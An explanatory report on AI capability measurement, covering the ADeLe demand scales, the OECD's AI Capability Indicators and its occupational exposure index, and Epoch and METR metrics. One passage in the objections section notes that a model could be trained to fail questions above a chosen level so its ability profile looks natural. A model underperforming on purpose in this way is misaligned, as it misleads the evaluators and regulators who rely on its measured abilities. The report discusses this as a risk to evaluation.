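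Knowing one's limits is also different from acting on that knowledge. Psychologists call the first monitoring and the second control, and *MIRROR* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests them separately. It tests how well a model estimates its chances of answering correctly in eight domains, and whether it changes its behaviour accordingly. It measures behaviour in five independent ways so that a model can't do well just by mastering one format.

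The OECD's descriptions and examples involve a good deal of control, such as asking a customer, delegating a job or giving up on it. In the three BIG-bench benchmarks, the model only chooses an answer from a list. A model could correctly choose "Unknown" for every unanswerable question and still guess what a customer wanted, instead of asking, when doing their shopping.

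## Can AI capability levels be calculated from test results instead?

AI capability levels can be calculated from test results for abilities that written questions can test. The ADeLe method (from "annotated demand levels") compares how demanding questions are with how often a model answers them correctly, and calculates the model's level on each of 18 scales. Nobody has to judge how capable the model is, but people still have to decide what the levels mean. The method doesn't yet cover physical tasks.

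Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced ADeLe in a preprint in March 2025, three months before the OECD released its indicators. They published the paper in *Nature* in 2026 under the same title, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Most of the figures below come from the preprint.

Four of the preprint's 25 authors, Hernández-Orallo, Jiang Chen, Kyllonen and Cheke, also worked on the OECD indicators. Ten of the 25 had Cambridge addresses, so the university had a much larger part in ADeLe than in the OECD's scales. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says Cambridge led the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes it as the work of Microsoft researchers with colleagues at Princeton and Valencia.

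### Rating the questions

The scales come partly from the list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo drew up with Vold. Zhou and colleagues kept seven that apply to written text and split some of them to make 11 cognitive scales, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (working out what others think and want). They added five scales for knowledge.

The last two scales measure what makes a question harder without changing the ability it tests. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums marked as one question require no more skill at arithmetic than one easy sum, but they give ten chances to make a mistake. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, from which a model might have memorised it. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75%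 for a question with four options.

For each of the 18 scales, a rubric describes six levels, from 0 to "5+", with three examples of each. The knowledge scales run from primary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a later analysis by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives examples from the spatial scale. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing instructions for assembling a complex machine is level 5.

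Every question gets a level on every scale. For example, in a classic psychological test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be at level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The questions came from 20 existing benchmarks, including law school entrance tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%, and kept only tasks with an objectively correct answer. After removing questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, they had 16,108 left. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each one on all 18 scales, making 289,944 ratings.

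Five of the authors checked a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. They measured agreement with a standard index:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the raters' levels for a question, and σ² is the variance we would expect from random ratings, which is about 2.9 for six levels. If three raters choose levels 2, 3 and 3, s² is 0.33 and the index is 0.89. The authors' agreement averaged 0.83, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a level. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with those levels averaged 0.86 and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied science. Researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. However, the authors were checking their own rubrics, and outsiders might agree less.

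### Reading a level off a curve

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, OpenAI's Babbage-002, answered 10% correctly and the strongest, o1, answered 84%. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the share of correct answers at each demand level. To limit the influence of other demands, at level 3 of a scale, for example, they counted only questions whose other demands were all at 3 or below.

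They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the usual formula for such a curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's demand level, θ is the model's ability and a is the steepness of the curve. When b equals θ, the probability of success is one half, so a model's ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

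The preprint's main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. The table uses that ability and the actual numbers of questions, but the steepness of 1 is invented.

| Demand level | Questions | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 91% |
| 3 | 663 | 79% |
| 4 | 2,366 | 57% |
| 5 | 699 | 33% |

With these chances, the model would answer 57% of the questions correctly. If a benchmark's makers included every level 5 question 500 times, the score would fall to 33%, although the model would be just as capable as before. Its chance of success at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. (The model's real score was 62%, and the same change would have taken it below 40%.)

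A model's level doesn't depend on which other models take the test, either. Psychometricians often use a whole group's results to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. That works because human populations change slowly, but the group of leading AI models changes every few months. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its index of AI capability. In a later essay, the ADeLe Team objects that the index's scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

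Someone who needed the model to be right 80% of the time would subtract (ln 4)/a, or about 1.4, from its ability of 4.3 and treat its level as 2.9.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues measure the area under the curve, which for a capable model almost equals θ, the level at which it succeeds half the time. With a steepness of 1, the area is ln(1 + e^θ), which is 4.31 when θ is 4.3 but 0.97 when θ is 0.5. The published levels of very weak models may therefore be somewhat higher than the "half the time" definition implies.

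The results suggest that developers can improve different abilities in different ways. Increasing model size mainly improved knowledge, though the gains shrank at the largest sizes. Reasoning models such as o1 did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at mind modelling and identifying relevant information. The mind-modelling result is based on only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on new questions

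If the demand levels capture what makes questions hard for AI, they should help predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't attempted. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to make this prediction from a question's 19 numbers. They compared it with a second random forest, which used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a small Llama model that they trained on the text of the questions.

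The table gives each method's average AUC (0.5 is guessing), with more weight on the better models.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand levels did no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but clearly better on unfamiliar benchmarks. Their forecasts were also closer to the real success rates. The average error was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, compared with 4 for Llama, and about 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 12. Training with the demand levels took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

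The word summary was a weak baseline because it averages the words of a question and ignores their order. Llama is the fairer comparison, and the demand levels' advantage over it nearly disappeared for o1, the most capable model. On new benchmarks, the demand levels predicted o1's successes with an AUC of 0.710, compared with 0.704 for Llama. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions, which seems plausible because o1 got most of the existing ones right.

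These results support the demand ratings more than the ability levels, because the random forest was trained on the questions' demands and the model's right and wrong answers, and never used an ability level such as 4.3. The predictions are good evidence that the ratings capture something real about difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as all 18, so the predictions are only weak evidence that there are 18 separate abilities.

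### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their makers say they test. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that require many different levels of that ability and little else. Many benchmarks failed to meet one of these conditions. A set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required a good deal of several other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Most benchmarks hardly tested mind modelling or spatial reasoning.

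The ADeLe Team later scored 14 of the benchmarks for validity. The validity score appears to be the percentage of abilities that a benchmark both claims to test and does test, out of all those it either claims to test or does test. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%. MMLU-Pro, which the OECD had used to show how little policymakers can learn from a benchmark result, got 17%, and nine benchmarks got zero.

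A zero is less damning than it sounds, because a test of medical calculations will naturally require some mathematics, and real work usually combines several abilities too. But the results are a good reason not to treat a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark as a measurement of reasoning. The same problem affects the OECD's scales, because its experts relied partly on benchmarks to decide which level AI had reached.

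### How many people could answer?

Zhou and colleagues wanted level 4 to mean the same on every scale, so they tied the levels to the number of people who could answer a question. A question's level is meant to be the lowest number l for which a random sample of 10^l people would almost always (95% of the time) include someone who answers correctly. (The preprint has "highest", but that must be a slip, because a larger sample always makes a correct answer more likely.) If p is the share of people who can answer and n is the size of the sample, the condition is

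1 − (1 − p)^n ≥ 0.95

which works out at p ≥ 3/n, roughly. At level 3, n is 1,000, so about 3 people in 1,000 must be able to answer. At level 4 it is 3 in 10,000.

The researchers based these levels on statistics about how many people reach each stage of education, instead of testing thousands of people. The statistics gave them a rough pattern for the knowledge scales, which they extended to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

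Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested that rule in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. The group, which again included Hernández-Orallo and other researchers from Cambridge and Valencia, took questions with known human results from five sources, including PISA and the international school mathematics and science test TIMSS. They rated the questions' demands with the ADeLe rubrics and asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do on each one. From these ratings and estimates, they calculated the factor by which the share of people who succeed falls with each step up a scale, which should have been 10 under the rule.

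| Scale | Fall in the number of people who succeed, per level |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 times |
| Attention | 17 times |
| Metacognition | 6.7 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 times |
| Comprehension and expression; spatial reasoning | About 1 (almost no fall) |

Romero and colleagues consider metacognition and knowledge well calibrated. This is generous, because at 5.1 times per level, two levels make a question 26 times rarer to solve, while the rule implies 100 times. For comprehension, questions that ADeLe rates as more demanding are hardly any harder for people. A model at level 4 for both comprehension and volume therefore hasn't matched equally rare human abilities, and it would be a mistake to compare its levels across scales without correcting for this.

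The corrections are uncertain because they depend on language models' estimates of how billions of untested people would score. To check these estimates, Romero and colleagues gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points from simply assuming that the subgroup was typical.

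On TIMSS, the adjusted predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was only 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment seems to have done more harm than good on a test that covers many countries, which is the kind of comparison a world scale requires.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considered the extrapolation too fragile and compared AI with schoolchildren instead. Using 183 TIMSS questions, it imagined a pupil aged 13 or 14 who answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right, and no others. It treated this as roughly a pupil at the top 20% mark. Real pupils are less consistent, so the imaginary one is probably a little stronger than that. Language models overtook this pupil in 2023 or 2024 on all seven groups of scales where the lab could make the comparison. This claim is much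 more modest than a comparison with humanity, but it is based on real children's answers.

### Abilities and tendencies

A capable system may still fail because of how it tends to behave. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, another team that includes Hernández-Orallo, extended the method to such tendencies, which they call propensities. More ability never makes a system perform worse, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is the best because it is worth $15 on average. An overly cautious system will take the $10, and a reckless one will gamble on the $500.

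Their formula therefore multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only within a band. Ability and propensity together predicted models' answers better than either alone. The experiments used simple multiple-choice questions on four propensities, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so it is still unclear how well the method works for something like dishonesty. The OECD's nine scales cover only capabilities.

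### How does ADeLe compare with the OECD's scales?

| | ADeLe | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 18 scales, tested with written questions | Nine scales, including vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence |
| Human reference point | The estimated share of people who could answer | Ordinary people on some scales, experts on others |
| Updating | Run each new model on the questions | Experts review the evidence and rate AI again |
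| Where judgement enters | Rubrics, choice of questions, method of calculation | Level descriptors, choice of evidence, the rating itself |

ADeLe has no scale for handling objects, and its rubrics don't fully cover navigation. Its coverage of social ability is also limited. The ADeLe Team's chart for knowledge of applied science uses more than 7,000 questions, compared with about 300 for mind modelling, and answering a written question about where Sally will look for her marble is very different from calming an angry customer. Researchers could write rubrics for physical tasks, but testing a robot on thousands of tasks would be slow and expensive. For now, only the OECD's scales can help assess whether AI can do a cleaner's or a nurse's work.

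For language models, ADeLe is much easier to update than the OECD's levels. Testing a large model on all the questions takes hundreds or thousands of hours on graphics chips, but a reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets for other benchmarks. Adding a benchmark to ADeLe takes experts a few hours to a few days, mostly to prepare the data and interpret the results. The OECD has to bring its specialists together again for each update, but they can also consider evidence other than sets of questions, such as a robotics competition.

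The ADeLe Team calls its approach "much more robust" because the OECD's experts assign levels to models without calculating them from experiments. It accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement ADeLe, especially for policymakers. The team has an obvious interest in the comparison, and its criticism doesn't fit the OECD's metacognition scale, which two ADeLe authors built from test questions. But it is right about the main difference. People who disagree about an ADeLe level can look up the questions, the ratings and the model's answers to find out why, which they can't do with an OECD rating.

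### Objections to the calculation

GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested, but it also rated the questions, helped to decide which ones to discard and helped to mark the answers. On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted GPT-4o's successes better than any other model's. Both rival predictors also did best on GPT-4o without using its ratings, so this result needn't mean that it rated questions by how hard it found them itself. The marking seems sound, since the researchers checked 100 marked answers by hand and agreed with 98.

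A more serious problem is that the curves treat each ability separately. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal science, which includes mathematics, but only 1 in natural science. If a question requires level 4 in the first and level 3 in the second, the model will probably fail because it doesn't know enough natural science. But because formal science is the question's highest demand, ADeLe counts the failure against the model's formal science ability and leaves the question out of its natural science curve. This matters more for models with more uneven abilities, and unevenness is one of the things a profile should reveal.

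Zhou and colleagues chose this method because a full analysis would need questions with every combination of levels, and six levels on 19 dimensions make about 600 trillion combinations. They suggest reducing the problem by adding questions that depend on only a few abilities.

Publishing the rubrics also makes cheating easier. A developer could train a model to fail questions above a chosen level, and the resulting profile would look natural. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that developers could use the same method to limit a dangerous model.

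The most pressing limit is at the top of the scales. Zhou and colleagues say their scales don't saturate, because a higher level is always possible, but the questions can still become too easy. None of them is rated above 5, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found that at least one model had passed level 5 on every group of scales. Levels above 5 therefore depend on how well a model does on questions that are too easy for it, and on an assumption built into the curve that success falls to zero at level 20. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the preprint. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for each scale, running from 5 to "10+". Experts would have to write these rubrics and illustrate them with questions too hard for the best models.

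## How are the ratings used to judge which jobs AI could affect?

The OECD estimates how close AI is to doing a job by comparing AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels the job requires. It published the resulting AI Exposure Measure on 26 May 2026. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026), the measure covers roughly 900 occupations. Office and administrative jobs are closest to what AI can already do, while social work, law and teaching are among the furthest away. The OECD wants the measure to help governments think about the next 5 to 10 years.

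### How a job gets its required levels

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* explains the basic method of comparing a job description with the level descriptors to decide what level the job needs on each scale. The job descriptions come from O*NET, the US occupations database, which lists each job's tasks, working conditions and required abilities.

The OECD tried this on adapting lessons and materials to students' needs, which is one of the tasks O*NET lists for teachers. It put the task at level 5 for language because teachers have to tailor their feedback to students with different backgrounds and skills. It also gave the task level 5 for social interaction, which includes responding to emotional cues, and level 4 for problem solving, which includes working out what is stopping a student from understanding. It called these judgements tentative.

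O*NET lists too many tasks for anyone to rate them all by hand. In 2025 the OECD planned to survey people who knew the jobs about a representative sample of tasks, then use AI and statistical inference to estimate the rest. The estimates would also cover ESCO, the European classification of occupations. In its summary of the finished measure, the OECD says only that it mapped the indicators to occupational requirements, which doesn't establish whether the survey took place.

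Job descriptions rarely mention the common-sense skills that Cheke and colleagues described, so a program that estimates a job's requirements from its description may set the required level for those skills too low. AI would then look closer to being able to do the job than it is.

O*NET also describes jobs as Americans do them. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) object that most exposure measures give an occupation the same score in every country, and they classify tasks separately for each of 124 countries. A bookkeeper who keeps paper ledgers and one who works entirely in accounting software have the same job title, but AI could take over the second one's work much more easily.

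The 2026 measure is narrower than the OECD's original idea. The OECD's 2025 technical report proposed an "AI Catch-Up Index" to link the indicators to occupations, and planned to examine both whole occupations and their individual tasks. AI could fully automate a task if it had every capability the task required, and people and AI might share the work if it had only some. The published index compares whole occupations, so one set of required levels has to represent tasks as different as a teacher's adapting lessons and taking attendance. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists task-level analysis among the possible next steps.

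### Calculating the gap

The OECD calls its result the AI Capability Gap Index. The simplest formula that fits the published figures adds up the levels AI is missing:

G_j = Σ_k max(0, R_jk − A_k)

Here R_jk is the level that occupation j requires on scale k, A_k is AI's level on that scale, and the sum runs over all nine scales. Taking the larger of zero and the difference gives AI no credit for exceeding a requirement, so strong vision can't make up for poor social skills.

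The OECD reports gaps as high as 6.4, so the index can't be an average over the nine scales. AI is at level 2 or 3 on each scale and the top level is 5, so an average gap could be at most 3. A weighted sum could produce such figures.

The AI levels are very probably those of November 2024, because the OECD's project page lists no revised ratings between the beta release and the exposure measure, although the first update was due in early 2026. If so, the levels for "current AI" were already 18 months old when the measure came out.

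The table applies the formula to a financial analyst. The required levels are invented, but the AI levels are the OECD's.

| Scale | Job requires | AI's level | Gap | Gap if AI reaches level 3 for problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem solving | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
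| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotic intelligence | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **3** |

Raising AI's language rating from 3 to 4 would not change the total, because the analyst's job requires only level 3. If AI gained one level each in problem solving, metacognition and knowledge, the total would fall to 1, and AI would fall short of the job's requirements only in social interaction.

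The OECD found something similar in its own data. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, high exposure would spread beyond clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, as well as parts of management and the life sciences. Many professional jobs apparently require skills only one level above AI's on several scales.

Teaching is further from what AI can do. By the formula above, adapting lessons has a gap of 2 for language, 3 for social interaction and 2 for problem solving, which adds up to 7 before counting the other six scales. But the OECD's average for education jobs is 5.8. That group includes less demanding jobs than teaching, and the OECD may also have set the requirements for a whole occupation below those of its hardest tasks.

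### Which jobs are closest to AI?

InvestmentNews gives these averages for the groups at either end of the ranking.

| Occupational group | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers, word processors and data entry keyers all have gaps at or near zero. The OECD explains that AI is closest to work involving routine information processing and tasks that can be reduced to rules. A billing clerk mostly handles standard documents, rarely has to calm anyone down and doesn't need to move around an unfamiliar building. Such a job can have a gap of zero even though AI is only at level 2 or 3, because the job doesn't require more than AI's level on any scale.

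The occupations furthest from AI include chief executives, judges, lawyers, psychiatrists, anaesthetists, ophthalmologists and firefighters. The reasons vary by occupation. A firefighter has to move and handle equipment in places that aren't set up for robots, while a psychiatrist has to understand what a patient means and take responsibility for a decision.

It is more surprising that factory and kitchen work are so close to AI, since the OECD rates robots at only level 2. This may be because the index adds up gaps without considering whether any one of them would prevent AI from doing the job. Suppose a kitchen job requires level 3 for manipulation and robotic intelligence, and AI meets its other requirements. The total gap is only 2, but a robot that can't pick up slippery food in a cluttered kitchen can't do the job. An office job could have the same total because AI falls one level short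 in both problem solving and metacognition, but an employer might still get useful work from AI by having a person check it.

The OECD says some occupations are more exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. The nine separate gaps are therefore much more useful than the total for anyone planning retraining.

Even a gap of zero doesn't mean that an employer could buy a system to do the job, because the OECD rates the best system on each scale. A gap of zero for bookkeeping, for example, may combine a language model's level for language with a planning program's level for problem solving. If bookkeeping requires level 2 for problem solving, a language model alone, at level 1, would have a gap of at least 1.

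### What it means to subtract one level from another

The levels are only ordinal, but subtracting AI's level from a job's requirement treats every step on a scale as equally large. Adding the nine results also assumes that a step in vision is as large as a step in social interaction and matters as much to the job.

These assumptions can change which of two jobs AI seems closer to being able to do. Suppose one job requires level 5 for language, where AI is at level 3. Another requires level 3 for each of social interaction, problem solving and metacognition, where AI is at level 2. AI meets all the other requirements of both jobs. The index gives the first job a gap of 2 and the second a gap of 3, so AI seems closer to the first. But if the step from level 4 to 5 in language is three times as large as each of the other steps, the first job's real gap is 1 + 3 = 4, and AI is closer to the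 second.

A gap of zero doesn't depend on the size of the steps, because it only requires AI's level to be at least as high as the job's on every scale. The results for billing clerks and data entry keyers are therefore more reliable than the finding that production work is closer to AI than sales, which depends on a difference of 0.6. We can also safely compare two jobs if one requires at least as much as the other on all nine scales, but most pairs don't meet this condition. A judge needs more language skill than a firefighter but much less physical skill, so which job is further from AI depends on how we weigh those skills.

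The zeros depend on the ratings. The language rating of 3, for example, was a borderline decision. If the OECD's experts had chosen 2, the gap would have been one level larger for every job that requires language at level 3 or above. For an office job, that increase alone would be more than the group's current average of 0.8.

Averaging the gaps within a group hides further differences. Ten occupations have an average gap of 0.8 if eight have a gap of 1 and two have none, or if one has a gap of 8 and nine have none. In the second case, a policy designed for a job with the average gap would suit none of the ten.

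### Why exposure doesn't predict job losses

The OECD warns that its index measures potential exposure and doesn't forecast automation or job losses. What happens will also depend on costs, regulation, whether employers adopt AI and how they reorganise work, and what societies allow. But InvestmentNews began its article by saying that clerical workers faced an immediate risk of displacement, and only later explained that a zero gap doesn't mean a job will disappear.

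In the same article, Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at the American firm LPL Financial, explains why AI might increase employment in an exposed field. When a service becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs extra workers. His example is diagnostic imaging, where centres were hiring in spring 2026 although many people had expected AI to reduce their staff. Demand for bookkeeping, however, had fallen, as we might expect from the OECD's ranking. Two industries are too few to test the theory, but they show that exposure alone doesn't determine whether employment rises or falls.

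*Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, an earlier study of 23 OECD countries, also found no clear overall link between exposure to AI and employment growth. In occupations where people used computers a lot, greater exposure went with faster employment growth. The study's exposure measure was developed before generative AI was in wide use, so the findings are weak evidence about today's systems.

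Newer evidence comes from the OECD's 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries. *The employment impact of AI* finds no sign of widespread job displacement so far, and few firms say AI played a major role in staff cuts. The risk seems greater for low-skilled workers, people early in their careers and employees of large firms. An index that gives everyone in an occupation the same score can't show that a new bookkeeper is more at risk than an experienced one.

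In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that exposure scores explained some, but far from all, of the differences in generative AI use between occupations. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used it, and people doing very similar work often made different choices about whether to use it.

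### Starting from benchmarks instead

The benchmark-based method that Hernández-Orallo described to the OECD comes from *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), by Songül Tolan, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They connected 59 kinds of work task to 14 cognitive abilities, and connected those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. In simplified form, an occupation's exposure is

E_j = Σ_t Σ_a w_jt m_ta r_a

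where w_jt is how much occupation j involves task t, m_ta is 1 if the task needs ability a and 0 if it doesn't, and r_a is the amount of research activity on benchmarks for that ability.

The abilities link tasks to benchmarks, so the researchers can assess tasks that no benchmark covers. For example, there may be no benchmark for settling an insurance claim, but the task requires comprehension, which many benchmarks test. The researchers found that some jobs that earlier automation had not affected might be more exposed to AI. They also found that AI researchers were working intensively on abilities, such as visual processing, that take up comparatively little of people's working time.

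The study is now mainly of historical interest because r_a reflects researchers' effort rather than AI performance. It also had no equivalent of R_jk, the level a job requires, so it couldn't show whether AI was good enough for the work.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, take a similar approach but use estimates of how well AI performs. They study AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps towards a goal without handing each one back to a person. For each task in an occupation, they multiply four numbers and then add the results:

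Exposure = Σ_t (importance × capability × coverage × adoption)

Capability scores come largely from benchmarks. Gupta and Kumar give AI 0.95 out of 1 for written comprehension, 0.88 for deductive reasoning and 0.10 for manual dexterity, then average such scores, weighting each ability by its importance to the occupation. Coverage is how much of a task an agent could do without human help. It falls by 25% if the task's description contains a word such as "negotiate", by 30% for words that suggest legal or professional responsibility, and by 40% for words that suggest physical work.

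Adoption depends on the region and year. For the San Francisco Bay Area in 2030, the formula gives an adoption value of about 0.91. This value is the same for every task, so it lowers all the scores slightly but doesn't change how occupations rank within the region.

Gupta and Kumar estimate that by 2030, 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will score at least 0.35 in the Bay Area, their threshold for moderate risk. Credit analysts and judges are among the most exposed, with scores between 0.43 and 0.47. These scores are well below the 0.65 threshold for high risk, and they are so close together that the ranking could easily change.

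### Where the rankings disagree

The two methods disagree most clearly about judges, who are among the occupations furthest from AI on the OECD's index. To illustrate with invented figures, deciding a case might have a capability score of 0.85 in Gupta and Kumar's method. Legal responsibility cuts this by 30% and adoption by a further 9%, so the task contributes 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.54 before weighting for importance. On the OECD's scales, the same task might require level 5 for language, problem solving and social interaction, which would give a gap of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Gupta and Kumar discount work that AI does well because the judge is responsible for it, whereas the OECD assesses whether AI can do the work at the level a judge needs.

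Gupta and Kumar's method also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A high score for reading raises the average for judges even if AI is poor at another ability the job needs. The coverage discount also depends on trigger words in a task's description. Gupta and Kumar give the example of consulting clients to resolve problems after a sale, which involves dealing with people but contains none of these words, and they acknowledge that coverage is too high for some tasks as a result. The OECD's ranking of judges is therefore a more believable guide to whether AI could do the whole job.

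Andrew Green, reviewing earlier measures for the OECD, listed chief executives among the occupations most exposed to progress in AI, along with other managers, business professionals, and scientists and engineers. The 2026 index puts chief executives among the occupations whose requirements AI is furthest from meeting. Both results can be right, because the earlier measures assessed whether AI was improving at abilities the job uses, not how close it was to meeting the job's requirements. Chief executives spend much of the day reading, writing and analysing, so better AI could change much of their work long before it could run a company.

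*Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, finds that exposure rankings vary widely with the method. Older measures of computerisation tended to pick out low-paid, repetitive jobs, while newer measures based on AI's capabilities tend to score analytical, administrative and managerial work higher. The OECD's index is also based on AI's capabilities, but its results partly resemble the older pattern, with factory and kitchen jobs near the top and managers much lower. Clerical work is highly exposed on both kinds of measure, so its place in the OECD's ranking depends least on the choice of method.

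## Which serves policymakers better, expert ratings or benchmark results?

For most questions about language models, benchmark results are now more useful to policymakers than the OECD's ratings, because other researchers can repeat them and new ones appear soon after each model's release. The OECD's scales are easier to understand, and they cover robots and social skills, for which there are few good tests. But in early December 2026 the published ratings still described the AI of November 2024.

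### Three measures that start from test results

Stanford University's AI Index is an annual report that collects benchmark results from many sources, along with figures on investment, regulation and public opinion. It doesn't combine the results into one score. Someone who wants to know how good AI is at mathematics can look up the mathematics benchmarks and see how the best scores have changed.

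The research group Epoch AI does combine them. Its Capabilities Index uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as ADeLe, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. The figures below are invented and use a = 1.

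| Model | Capability | Score on an easy benchmark (D = 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| Newer | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Newest | 4 | 98% | 88% |

The newest model scores only 3 points higher than the previous one on the easy benchmark, which is close to saturation, but 15 points higher on the hard one. The index shows a gain of one unit whichever benchmark is used, so Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from enough other models connect the benchmarks.

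METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests which ones a model can complete. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the best models' time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

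That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that used information up to October 2025, gave a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached only about 40 minutes by February 2026. Two end points give only a rough trend, but seven months was clearly too long a doubling time for this period.

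### Can a non-specialist understand them?

The OECD argues that benchmark results alone are unclear to people outside AI, and that with its scales, policymakers don't have to interpret tests themselves. It also says policymakers can use the scales to check technology leaders' claims about AI.

The OECD is right that its descriptions are easier to follow. Most people can picture a robot that sets a table but can't unload a dishwasher, whereas a score of 3 on a capability index means nothing to them until someone explains what a model at 2 couldn't do. The OECD's point about checking claims is weaker. A minister who reads that AI is at level 3 for language still has to trust the experts who chose the level. If a company announces a new model, the minister can't use the scales to check the company's claims until someone has rated the model.

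The OECD also overstates the contrast when it says that the AI Index doesn't compare AI capabilities with human abilities. The 2025 edition charts results on several benchmarks against human baselines. Hobbs and colleagues give other examples, which policymakers can understand without a five-level scale. On a set of PhD-level science questions, AI went from barely better than guessing in 2023 to outperforming human experts. Another benchmark used well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing and industrial engineering. Expert graders judged the leading AI system's work to be at least as good as a person's 47.6% of the time.

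METR's figures, which are in hours of human work, are also easy to grasp but easy to misread. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for a day and a half. The Government Office for Science warns that the figure applies to particular tasks at partial reliability and doesn't imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

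The reliability matters a great deal. Suppose a model's chance of completing a task is

P = h / (h + t)

where h is its time horizon and t is how long the task takes a person. This is a simple version of the curve METR fits, with an invented steepness. If h is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task can't be longer than about seven minutes. A software team that checks everything before using it might be happy with a model that fails half the time. An office that pays benefits automatically would need something much closer to the seven-minute figure.

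### Do they cover what matters?

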